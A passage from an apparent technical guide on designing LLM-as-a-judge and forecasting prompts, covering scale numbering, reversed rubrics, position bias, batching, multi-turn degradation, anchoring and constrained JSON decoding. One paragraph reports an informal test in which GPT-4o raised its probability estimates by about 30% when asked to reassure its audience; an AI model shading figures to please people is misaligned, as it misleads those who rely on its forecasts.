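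Changing one feature moved scores by about 0.10 on average and changed the category of about 20% of texts. The effect was similar for all three features but varied widely between tasks. For toxicity, 29% to 40% of comments changed category, compared with 13% to 15% of texts for political leaning and 8% to 10% for sentiment.

Sentiment and political leaning run between two opposites, so a scale with zero in the middle suits them, but toxicity runs from none to a lot. When the scale included negative numbers and allowed decimals, the models put 47% to 52% of comments in the top third of the scale. Without negative numbers, they put 12% to 22% there. The prompt told them to give the lowest score to any text with no toxicity, but for many comments they seem to have used zero to mean no toxicity instead. Toxicity was the only quality of this kind in the study, so something else about the task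 may have contributed.

People make a similar shift. In a 1991 survey experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, respondents chose the lower half of a scale less often when its numbers ran from −5 to +5 than when they ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same. They took the negative numbers to mean the opposite of the quality being rated, not just its absence.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found a smaller version of the same problem. They had ten models rate 521 sentences for toxicity on four scales, then converted the scores to a 1-to-7 scale to compare them with human ratings. Scores from the −3-to-3 scale were on average 0.31 points too high, about 5% of the range. In the worst case, changing the scale moved a model's average score by 0.93 points. The other three scales typically differed by only 0.07 points.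 Longer prompts that described each level also reduced the problem.

Not all of the 0.10 shift that Jo and colleagues found reflects a change of judgement. They didn't subtract run-to-run variation, and a coarse scale forces a model to round. If judgements were spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding would move them by 0.125 on average on a 3-point scale and by 0.0125 on a 21-point scale. The measured shifts between decimals and whole numbers were 0.146 on the 3-point scale and 0.078 on the 21-point scale, so rounding could explain most of the first but little of the second. In the three models tested at several reasoning effort settings, going from the lowest to the highest reduced the average shift by only 0.006 to 0.016.

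### Turning the scale upside down

If a judge model follows the descriptions in a rubric, it shouldn't matter which number stands for which description. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this by reversing the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent", while keeping the criteria the same. Seven judges scored responses from five public test sets, and the researchers converted the reversed scores back to the normal scale by subtracting them from 6, or from 11 on a ten-point scale. Each judge also scored everything a second time on the normal scale, so the researchers could calculate excess disagreement, the part of the change in scores that repeat runs don't explain.

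Excess disagreement was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and test set, and zero in the other one. In 25 of them, it was more than 2 percentage points and its confidence interval lay entirely above zero. These are the results for two judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries:

| Judge | Agreement, normal scale twice | Agreement, normal and reversed | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
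| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | about 17 points |
| gpt-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | about 4 points |

Reversing the scale affects Gemma more than gpt-5.4, although the two models look equally robust in the middle column. gpt-5.4 changes many of its scores even when the prompt stays the same, so the reversal adds little disagreement. Gemma almost always repeats its scores on the normal scale, so nearly all of its disagreement comes from the reversal. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, Gemma had the highest raw agreement of the seven judges (62.3%) but also the largest excess disagreement (33.3 points).

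These figures use repeat runs of the normal scale only. For GPT-4o mini on part of SummEval, Kim and colleagues also did repeat runs of the reversed scale. The model's scores were slightly less repeatable on the reversed scale, so including both baselines reduced the excess from 25.2 points to 23.4.

Six of the seven judges were most sensitive to reversal when they rated a summary's coherence or relevance. They were least sensitive when rating factual consistency, which they could check against the original article. Reversal can also change which system looks best. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the system rankings from the two directions had a correlation of only 0.29 on one test set.

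The researchers suggest scoring each item on both the normal and the reversed scale and averaging the two scores. If a response gets a 4 on the normal scale and a 3 on the reversed one, the reversed score converts to 6 − 3 = 3 and the average is 3.5. The averaged scores agreed with human ratings better than a single normal score did in 13 of 14 comparisons. On the test sets where the task was to identify the better response, averaging raised accuracy in 17 of 21 comparisons and lowered it in two. For example, gpt-oss-120B improved from 85.2% to 88.5% on RewardBench.

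Much of this gain may come from having two scores instead of one. In a fairer test with four open models, the researchers compared the average of one normal and one reversed score with the average of two normal scores and the average of two reversed scores. The mixed average was not clearly better than both alternatives in any of the 20 comparisons. On RewardBench, for instance, Gemma's mixed average was 2.8 points more accurate than two normal scores but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. A requester who already plans to score everything twice can reverse one of the runs at little risk, and the result will depend less on an arbitrary choice of direction.

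### How many levels to use

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models agreed most closely with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Six models and 12 graduate students each scored 150 items on three scales. The items came from six test sets on topics including toxicity, moral choices and summary quality.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is 1 when two raters give exactly the same scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently more generous. If people give three texts scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a model gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but the ICC is 0.33.

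| Scale | ICC among people | ICC among models | ICC between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The 0-to-5 scale's advantage over the 0-to-100 scale is small and doesn't hold for every task. The 0-to-100 scale did best for sentence similarity (0.928 against 0.905 for 0 to 5), and the 0-to-10 scale did best for chatbot conversations (0.570 against 0.517). People also agreed with each other least on the 0-to-10 scale, so its poor overall result may not be entirely due to the models. Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.5 on the 0-to-5 scale, so the study compared ranges of numbers rather than numbers of levels.

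Other studies reached different conclusions. In tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales did slightly better than the 1-to-7 and −3-to-3 scales, with an average error of 0.44 points per item instead of 0.55. The problem with the −3-to-3 scale explains some of that difference. The best scale also depended on which model did the rating. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked in the top three of ten models for sentiment on the seven-point scales, but between eighth and tenth on the 0-to-100 scale.

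Among the whole-number scales that Jo and colleagues tested, ratings on the three-point scale agreed least with human labels for sentiment. For political leaning, agreement was best with three points and fell as the scale got longer. But the human labels for political leaning had only three categories (left, centre and right), so a model using the three-point scale was making the same distinction as the labels.

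A five-level scale is a reasonable default. In the item response theory study, it did better than three levels and about as well as seven. Five levels are also few enough to describe each one properly. This evidence doesn't show that five is best for a new task.

Merging levels after scoring is risky. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), judges scored AI agents' use of software tools as 0, 0.5 or 1. Replacing every 0.5 with a 0 or a 1 produced a new ranking of judges that had almost no correlation with the old one (0.03). The rule always resolved a 0.5 in favour of the correct answer, so the judges that gave 0.5 most often gained most. A different rule would have produced a different ranking. It's safer to store the original scores and decide how to merge them before looking at the results.

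### Order, labels and favourite numbers

A rubric that lists five levels resembles a multiple-choice question, and models often favour options in certain positions. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, measured this bias by rearranging the levels so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge without a position preference would then choose each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first level listed 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%, so listing the levels from 1 to 5 would tend to raise its scores. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no preference. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine.

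Averaging ratings over several orders of the levels removes most of this bias. For GPT-OSS-20B, averaging over ten different orders raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.083 compared with ten runs in the same order. The gain was small or absent for judges with little bias. The orders can be random, and the first three give about two thirds of the benefit. Order matters most when the ratings are used to pick the best response. With four responses to choose from, changing the order of the levels changed which one was rated highest for 15% to 41% of prompts.

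Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how the order and labels of the levels affect scores. On one test set, listing the levels from 5 down to 1, with 5 still the best score, changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of those from the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Replacing 1 to 5 with the letters E to A changed 18.2% and 30.5% of their scores, respectively, and using Roman numerals changed 16.5% and 33.0%. The researchers didn't subtract run-to-run variation, so the true effects are probably smaller.

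Although many scores changed, their agreement with human scores changed little. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.567 with ordinary numbers, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. The researchers recommend trying unusual formats such as letters or a descending order, but the gains are small and depend on the judge model. Roman numerals lowered Qwen3-8B's correlation from 0.509 to 0.481. Ordinary numbers are easier to process and explain, so they are preferable unless a test shows a clear benefit from another format.

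Models also favour certain numbers regardless of the text. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this by asking models for a random number within the scoring range. They used ten differently worded requests and averaged the token probabilities. A model with no favourites would give every number the same probability, *u*. If it gives the number *y* a probability of *q*(*y*) instead, the researchers correct its later ratings by multiplying the probability of each score by

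(*u*/*q*(*y*))^λ

and then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. The setting λ controls the strength of the correction.

Suppose a model asked for a random number from 1 to 5 gives 4 a probability of 0.4, and gives 3 and 5 a probability of 0.2 each. The equal share *u* is also 0.2, so with λ = 1 the correction halves the weight of 4 and doesn't change the weights of 3 and 5. If the model rates a text 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the corrected probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1, are 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14, and the average score falls from 3.80 to 3.71.

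The researchers tested five small open models. The best version of the method added a description of the rating task to the request for a random number. It raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.344 to 0.380 for summaries and from 0.619 to 0.715 for sentence similarity. Most of the second gain came from Llama-3.1-8B, which improved from 0.07 to 0.47, while Qwen2.5-14B only went from 0.816 to 0.821. The average hardly changed for the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The correction can therefore help a poor judge much more than a good one. It also requires token probabilities and some human scores for choosing λ, so many users of commercial models can't apply it.

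### What a rubric can and can't do

A detailed rubric didn't make scores less sensitive to the scale. Jo and colleagues ran every test both with a short prompt and with a rubric in which the model rated several aspects of the text, such as insults, threats and profanity for toxicity, before giving a final score. Average sensitivity to each of the three scale features differed by at most 0.007 between the two. The rubric listed what to look for, but didn't define how much of it should count as a 3 or a 4 on one scale or a 7 on another.

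More detail can also change how strict a judge is. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had models mark 600 answers to very difficult exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the right answer supplied. Accuracy averaged 96.5% and hardly depended on the prompt. But with the shortest prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong answers marked correct, compared with 52% with the longest. The longer prompt is therefore a better choice for someone who wants to avoid accepting wrong answers.

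Adding a sample answer also helps. When Li, Dou and colleagues added an answer that deserved a 5, between 35% and 49% of scores changed and agreement with people generally improved. Samples that deserved a lower score worked less well, because several judges then gave that score too often.

The strongest results for rubrics come from RULERS, a scoring method that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. A model first turns the written rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and must cite evidence from the text, which software checks where it can. In the last step, calibration, the software uses 200 texts with human scores to learn how to convert the checklist results into the scores people would give.

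Hong and colleagues compared RULERS with asking for one overall score and with CheckEval, an earlier checklist method. The table shows agreement between GPT-4o mini and human raters, measured with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Method | School essays | Essays by English learners | Summaries | Descriptions of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
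| One overall score | 0.458 | 0.240 | 0.328 | 0.492 |
| One overall score, calibrated | 0.541 | 0.345 | 0.366 | 0.561 |
| CheckEval | 0.463 | 0.105 | 0.274 | 0.562 |
| CheckEval, calibrated | 0.546 | 0.328 | 0.389 | 0.582 |
| RULERS | 0.708 | 0.529 | 0.398 | 0.614 |

Without calibration, CheckEval was clearly better than a single overall score on only one of the four tasks. Calibration helped both methods on every task and accounts for a third to just over half of the difference between a single overall score and RULERS.

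RULERS was still the best method for this judge, although CheckEval did better on summaries with both of the Llama models tested. RULERS' calibration used separate results for several qualities of each text, so it could learn how much weight people give to each quality. Calibration for the other methods used only the final score. Some of RULERS' advantage may therefore come from learning the raters' priorities rather than from a better reading of the text. Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, though this effect is uncertain given the margins of error. Evidence also makes the scores easier for a person to check.

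### Choosing a scale by testing it

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with five to ten points, using 30 samples and three judges, and chose a five-point rubric for *PersistBench*. This test set measures whether AI assistants misuse stored information about a user, for example by bringing someone's medical history into an unrelated conversation. For a separate test of whether assistants use helpful memories, they kept a three-level scale for using all, some or none of the relevant memories.

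Thirty samples are enough to reject a bad scale but too few to tell which of two good ones is better. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of 30 samples, that agreement rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The researchers counted a score of 3 or higher on the five-point scale as a failure, so the failure rate depends only on the boundary between 2 and 3. The descriptions of those two levels therefore need the most care.

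For a new rating task, the first step is to match the numbers to the quality. If the quality can be absent, the scale should start at 0 or 1 and go up. Negative numbers only make sense for opposites, such as negative and positive sentiment. The earlier rating request about flood forecasts combined two questions: how strongly the claim is worded and how many cases it covers. Judges are worse at noticing changes in strength, so it makes sense to rate the two separately. A rubric for strength could look like this:

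```
Evidence: In one river basin, the new method reduced the
forecast error in 7 of 10 floods.
Claim: The new method substantially and consistently improves
flood forecasts in this basin.
Rate how much the claim overstates the strength of the evidence.
Ignore how many places or cases the claim covers.
0 = Not at all. The wording is as cautious as the evidence
    requires.
1 = Slightly. The claim leaves out a small uncertainty.
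2 = Moderately. The claim presents a likely result as certain.
3 = Strongly. The claim also exaggerates the size or regularity
    of the effect.
4 = Extremely. The evidence doesn't support the effect at all.
Give one whole number from 0 to 4.
```

Every level has a description, and 0 means no overstatement. The claim in the example should get a 3. A sample claim for each level would make the rubric even clearer, but a single sample from the middle of the scale could draw too many scores towards that level.

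The next step is to score a sample of texts again on a second scale. Changing the numbers from 0–4 to 1–5 while keeping the descriptions tests whether the numbers matter. Changing to 0–10 also tests the number of levels, but adds rounding differences. Running each scale twice lets the requester subtract the ordinary variation between runs. If converted scores differ by an average of 0.07 between scales and 0.04 between repeat runs, the change of scale accounts for about 0.03.

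Checking whether the conclusions change with the scale is also useful. If 30% of claims are in the top category on one scale and 45% on the other, neither percentage is safe to report as a fact about the claims. A finding that press releases overstate their evidence more than journal articles do is more trustworthy if it appears on both scales.

Finally, people should score some of the same texts with the same rubric. Their labels have to measure the same quality as the model's scores. In the toxicity data that Jo and colleagues used, the human label was the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, not how toxic it was. The models' scores correlated with those labels at only 0.24 to 0.38, whichever scale they used.

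Human labels can also correct a judge that is too strict or too generous. If people give an average of 2 to texts that the judge scores 3, software can replace each 3 with a 2. About 100 labelled texts may be enough. In the RULERS tests with GPT-4o mini, using 200 texts instead of 100 raised agreement only from 0.702 to 0.708 for school essays, but from 0.339 to 0.398 for summaries. The requester should measure the improvement on labelled texts that were not used to make the correction.

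## Arranging the conversation

The flood rubric rates one claim at a time. Someone with hundreds of claims could send each one in a new request, work through them in one long conversation, or put many into a single prompt. Even with identical instructions, the model then has different text available when it scores, for example, claim 17:

| Layout | What the requester sends | What the model can use when it scores claim 17 |
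|---|---|---|
| Fresh request | The rubric, the evidence and claim 17 | Only that text |
| Later turn | "Now rate claim 17", after 16 other claims in the same conversation | The rubric, the first 16 claims, its own 16 scores and reasons, and any comments from the requester |
| Batch | The rubric and claims 1 to 25, with a request for 25 scores | All 25 claims, including those after claim 17, and the 16 scores it has just written |

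In a conversation, the software normally resends the whole exchange with each new message, so the model's replies become part of its next prompt. When the model scores items in a batch, the scores it has already written influence the next one in the same way.

### Long conversations

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models perform when they get their instructions gradually. They split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming and school mathematics into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The 15 models scored 39% lower on average than when they received the full instruction at once. When one message listed all the pieces, they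 kept 95% of their original performance, so the change in wording explains little of the loss.

The models became much less consistent. The researchers ran each conversation ten times. The 90th percentile of the scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between it and the 10th percentile more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Models often gave a full answer before they had all the information, then relied too heavily on that answer. In a smaller test with two models, the gap was still about 30 points or more at temperature 0.

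Restating all the instructions at the end helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when it received the instructions gradually, 76.6 when a last message repeated them all, and 90.9 when it received the same list in a fresh conversation. The earlier exchange therefore lowered its score by about 14 points.

Newer models still have this problem. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a loss of 0.137 on a 0-to-1 scale for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for GPT-4o. They then replaced each of the models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged" and had the models write the last answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so the success rate rose from 69% to 75%. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. A test on 40 Qwen3-14B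 conversations that had gone badly controlled for this variation, and removing the replies still raised the average score by 0.36.

Removing earlier replies raised scores by 0.223 when the models had to choose commands for other software. It lowered scores by 0.133 in programming, perhaps because the earlier replies preserved useful code as well as mistakes.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models misread what the user wants rather than lack the ability to do the task. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to reach 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance in multi-turn conversations, so the problem is at least partly fixable. Someone requesting a forecast or rating usually has all the information at the start and can avoid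 the problem by sending it in one message.

These experiments didn't involve forecasts or ratings. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It found that common measures of a model's confidence tended not to stay calibrated over a conversation, and that confidence didn't reliably increase as the model received more information.

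### Asking a model to rate its own answer

A natural way to get a confidence level is to ask a question, wait for the answer and then ask, "How sure are you?" Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that this layout inflates the result. They put the same answer either in an assistant message, as if the model had written it, or in a user message. They then asked how likely it was to be correct, and measured confidence in three ways. The table shows how much higher the results were for assistant messages, on multiple-choice exam questions:

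| Measure of confidence | Extra confidence, six open models | Extra ECE, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 0.098 | 7.6 points |
| Written percentage | 18.1 points | 0.179 | 11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 0.261 | 22.2 points |

The size of the effect varied widely between models. For written percentages, it ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B. Flattery would have the opposite effect, raising a model's confidence in the user's answers.

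The improvement in calibration is less impressive than it looks, because any change that lowered the confidence ratings would have helped. The models rated all four options for every question, so only a quarter of the answers were correct and the average confidence should have been 25%. Even with the answers in user messages, the average confidences for the four options added up to between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, compared with between 198% and 315% with assistant messages. The pattern also appeared on questions without listed options, including mathematics problems. The main results don't include AUROC, so they don't show whether the lower ratings were also more informative.

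A requester who wants a model to check its own work should start a new conversation and present the answer without saying who wrote it:

```
Question: Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?
Proposed answer: Nitrogen
Give the probability that the proposed answer is correct,
from 0 to 1.
```

This requires a second request, as does having a model answer freely and then put the answer into a fixed format. Any threshold for sending answers to a human reviewer also has to be set again for this layout.

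### Many items in one prompt

Batching many items into one prompt saves money because the model reads the instructions only once. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) tested whether the other items in a batch affect the judgment of each one. Five models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged whether 2,000 online comments were harmful and whether 2,000 student answers were correct, in random batches of 25. Shuffling the items into new batches changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, while renaming the item labels or rewording the instructions changed at most 8.4%. For four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15% of decisions.

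A test of accuracy would hardly have detected this. The AUROC against human labels differed by only −0.033 to +0.010 between batches and single items in the five smaller models. Small shifts in a model's underlying scores can change many decisions, because many items lie close to the threshold. Suppose a model accepts half of all items, and a change of batch accounts for a share *D* of the variance in its underlying scores. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, the share of decisions that change is

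arccos(1 − *D*)/π

A share of just 1% changes 4.5% of decisions, and a share of 10% changes 14.4%.

Most of the effect of batching came from the order of the other items and the position of the item itself. The choice of other items had a smaller effect. Taking a majority vote over nine different orders of each batch removed less than half of the changes. Smaller batches didn't help much either. With five items per prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions still differed from those the model made when given one item at a time.

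When the single-item decision and the majority verdict of 15 batches differed, the majority verdict matched the human label more often than the single-item decision did in four of the ten combinations of model and task. Batched decisions were much more stable on the easy task of rating reviews from one to five stars, where new batches changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions about whether a review was positive (four stars or more).

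Each verdict can also affect the next one. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. Up to 3.4 points of this 6.4-point gap could arise even if verdicts didn't affect each other, because accepting one good proposal leaves fewer good ones among the other 29. The rest suggests that the judge tended to alternate between accepting and rejecting, and two other judges showed a similar pattern.

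Asking for several scores on one text causes similar problems. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging several criteria in one request reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two judges more lenient. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the order of the criteria affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion.

Single requests need not cost much more than batches. Many providers store the opening part of a prompt and charge a reduced price when later requests reuse it, which is called caching. If the shared instructions have *S* tokens, each item has *L* tokens, and the provider charges a fraction *c* of the normal price for cached tokens, the input cost per item is

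- *cS* + *L* for single requests with caching
- *S*/*k* + *L* for batches of *k* items without caching

With 2,000 tokens of instructions, 100 tokens per item, batches of 25 and *c* = 0.1, a single-item request costs as much as 300 ordinary tokens with caching and 2,100 without it. An item in a batch costs 180. Caching works only if the shared instructions come before the item and meet the provider's minimum length, which is between 512 and 4,096 tokens for Anthropic and OpenAI models. These figures exclude the cost of the answers and of storing the instructions the first time.

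### Linked questions and the order of evidence

Asking logically related questions in the same request makes it easier for the model to avoid contradicting itself. For example, a launch before 1 June can't be less likely than a launch before 1 May, but a model that gets the two questions in separate requests may answer 55% for June and 60% for May. When it gets both at once, though, it may fit its second answer to a bad first one.

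In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places, either in separate requests or as one list. The listed answers were consistent with one another, but they followed the data less closely than separate answers and more often broke the constraints set by the known points and the stated type of curve. Separate answers also became more varied, as they should, when the prompt warned that many curves could fit the points. When software used the predictions to search for the lowest point of a surface, separate requests led to better results.

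When someone needs a total, it's better to ask directly for a range for the total than to combine forecasts from separate requests, because separate forecasts don't include the correlation between their errors. Suppose a model estimates the number of rocket launches in each of four quarters, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 4. But one accident could ground the rockets for the whole year, so the errors may be correlated. If the correlation is 0.5 for every pair of quarters, the standard deviation of the total is √40, or about 6.3.

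The order of the evidence also affects the answer. Lei and Cooper added points to the prompt one at a time and measured the models' confidence as the token probability of their predictions. Confidence typically fell at first and then recovered. It reached its lowest level earlier when the most informative points came first, and it recovered least when a contradictory point arrived late. The same points in a different order could produce a different final prediction, whereas a standard statistical method gave the same final result in any order. The models answered without reasoning first, so the effect may differ in models that reason at length.

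A forecasting system that searches for news over many steps can keep the whole history or carry forward only a summary. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compared the two on 100 questions. The summary contained the current probability, the main evidence on each side and any open questions. Scores used the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. The system scored 75.1 with the summary and the latest search result, and 72.7 with the full history. The difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 4.4), but dropping the old search results did not noticeably worsen the forecasts.

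### Earlier scores, market prices and audiences

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to move toward a number seen beforehand. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judge models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. In one version of the prompt, they described the text as a revision and added an earlier score, picked at random between 0 and 3.99. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with this version. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it scored 4 or more fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points.

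The prompt with the earlier score also mentioned a revision and the number of attempts so far, so the score wasn't the only change. All the earlier scores were low, so the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would raise ratings. In closer tests of GPT-4.1, the size of the earlier score made almost no difference to the rating of one text, but the rating of another rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score.

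Telling the model to ignore the earlier score does not reliably remove its influence. On one text, the earlier score lowered GPT-4.1's rating by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with a warning and 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. A warning did work when GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three categories. Adding a wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74.4% with or without the label. In another set of messages, which an earlier classifier had all got wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without the old label and 11.3% with it. A model that checks earlier work should therefore judge the item before it receives the earlier verdict.

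A market price is a more useful anchor because it contains real information. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, adding the price to the prompt substantially improved forecasts on market questions. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied bets on which words companies would use in earnings calls, got better-calibrated forecasts by having the model treat the price as a baseline to evaluate. But a model can just copy the price, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns, and a good score is then little evidence of the model's own forecasting ability.

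The requester can instead get a forecast *p* without showing the price *m*, and combine them afterwards:

combined forecast = *w* × *p* + (1 − *w*) × *m*

With a forecast of 70%, a price of 50% and a weight *w* of 0.2, the result is 54%. This keeps the model's own forecast available for scoring. Whether combining helps depends on the model and the market. In *ForecastGym* (2026), the average forecast of four models had a Brier score of 0.219. Combining it with the market price at a weight of 0.2 gave a score of 0.179, slightly worse than the market's 0.176. *AIA Forecaster* found that putting about a third of the weight on its own system and the rest on the market price beat either alone on questions from a set of liquid markets. On ForecastBench questions, where the system was better than the market, adding the price didn't help.

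Mentioning an audience can also change a forecast. In an informal experiment, a user asked GPT-4o for the probability that researchers would solve AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) before 2040. The prompt named either a researcher or a policymaker as the audience, with or without saying that the model was trying to reassure them. The user ran each of the four versions eight times in separate conversations. Asking for reassurance raised the estimates by nearly 30% for both audiences. When the user repeated the question within one conversation, the reassuring estimates drifted down and the others drifted up. These 32 separate answers to one unresolved question are only an illustration, but the audience doesn't affect the chance of the event. If readers need a reassuring explanation, the software can store the forecast first and then ask the model for the explanation in a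 second request.

### A default layout

The safest default is to put each item in a fresh request, with the shared instructions first, then the dated evidence, then the item. The request should leave out earlier scores, the model's previous answers, the intended audience and, for an independent forecast, any market price. If models exchange views, for example in rounds of feedback among panellists, each should give its first estimate before it receives the others' estimates.

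Batching is worth testing when there are many clear-cut items. The requester can score a sample of 200 items twice with one item per request and twice in batches, reshuffling the batches between runs. Suppose the two single runs disagree on 4% of items, the two batched runs on 12%, and a single run and a batched run on 14%. By the earlier formula, the excess disagreement is (96 + 88)/2 − 86 = 6 points. The 12% also matters because that many verdicts can change when the batches are reshuffled, which makes batching a poor choice here for decisions about individual items. It might still be acceptable for estimating an overall average if that average is the same in both layouts. If the two batched runs disagreed on only 5% of items and matched human labels as well as the single runs did, the saving would justify batching.

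Asking linked forecasting questions together is worthwhile if it removes contradictions without worsening the Brier score on resolved questions. If the questions are asked separately, software can repair some contradictions afterwards. For example, if a model gives 60% for a launch before 1 May and 55% for one before 1 June, replacing both with 57.5% improves the combined Brier score whatever happens. A joint request is more useful when the links are too complicated for a simple rule. The requester should repeat the joint request with the questions in different orders, so that one bad opening answer doesn't determine the whole set.

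## Requesting JSON and what it does to the answer

When a requester collects hundreds of forecasts or ratings, each answer has to arrive in a form that software can read, and that form is usually JSON. There are three ways to get it:

- ask for JSON in the prompt, as the sample requests at the start did
- send a schema with the request and have the service enforce it through constrained decoding
- let the model answer in ordinary prose, then use a second request to turn that answer into JSON

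A prompt can ask any model for JSON, but the reply often contains other text too. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that judge models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. Software can usually find the JSON and discard the rest. Broken syntax is harder to repair, as when Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets in the same tests.

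Constrained decoding prevents broken syntax unless the reply reaches its length limit before the record is complete. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that constraining output to JSON also slowed two open models by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

The third method needs two requests. For the flood claim, they could look like this:

```
Request 1
[evidence, claim and rubric]
Explain how much the claim overstates the strength of the
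evidence, then give one whole number from 0 to 4.
```

Request 2
Copy the final score from the text below into JSON with the
field "score". Don't rate the claim again. If the text gives no
score, use null.
Text: [the answer to request 1]
```

### One step of constrained decoding

Suppose a judge model has written `{"score": ` and the schema permits only a whole number from 0 to 4. The model computes its usual probabilities for the next token. The software then sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero (masking) and scales up the others so that they sum to 1 again (renormalising). With invented numbers:

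| Next token | Model's probability | After masking | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| a quotation mark | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| "about" | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

If *p*(*t*) is the model's probability for token *t*, the constrained probability of a permitted token is

*p*(*t*)/*Z*

where *Z* is the total probability of all permitted tokens, here 0.60. A forbidden token gets zero. The software repeats this calculation for every token in the record.

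An unquoted 3 is four times as probable as an unquoted 2 both before and after the mask. But if the model would always have followed the quotation mark with a 2, the total probabilities before the mask were 0.48 for a score of 3 and 0.42 for a score of 2, which is close to a tie. The mask changed these to 0.80 and 0.20 because it removed the quoted 2 without adding its probability to the unquoted 2. If we ignore the answers that start with "about", the average score rises from 2.53 to 2.80.

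Small details of the format can have this effect. *Lost in Space* (2025), which tested constrained decoding for labelling texts, found substantial differences between formats that look the same to a person. For example, models usually put a space before an answer, so a format that doesn't allow one blocks the token they would normally choose. The paper recommends allowing the space, preferring numbers and trying several formats.

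### The dispute over accuracy

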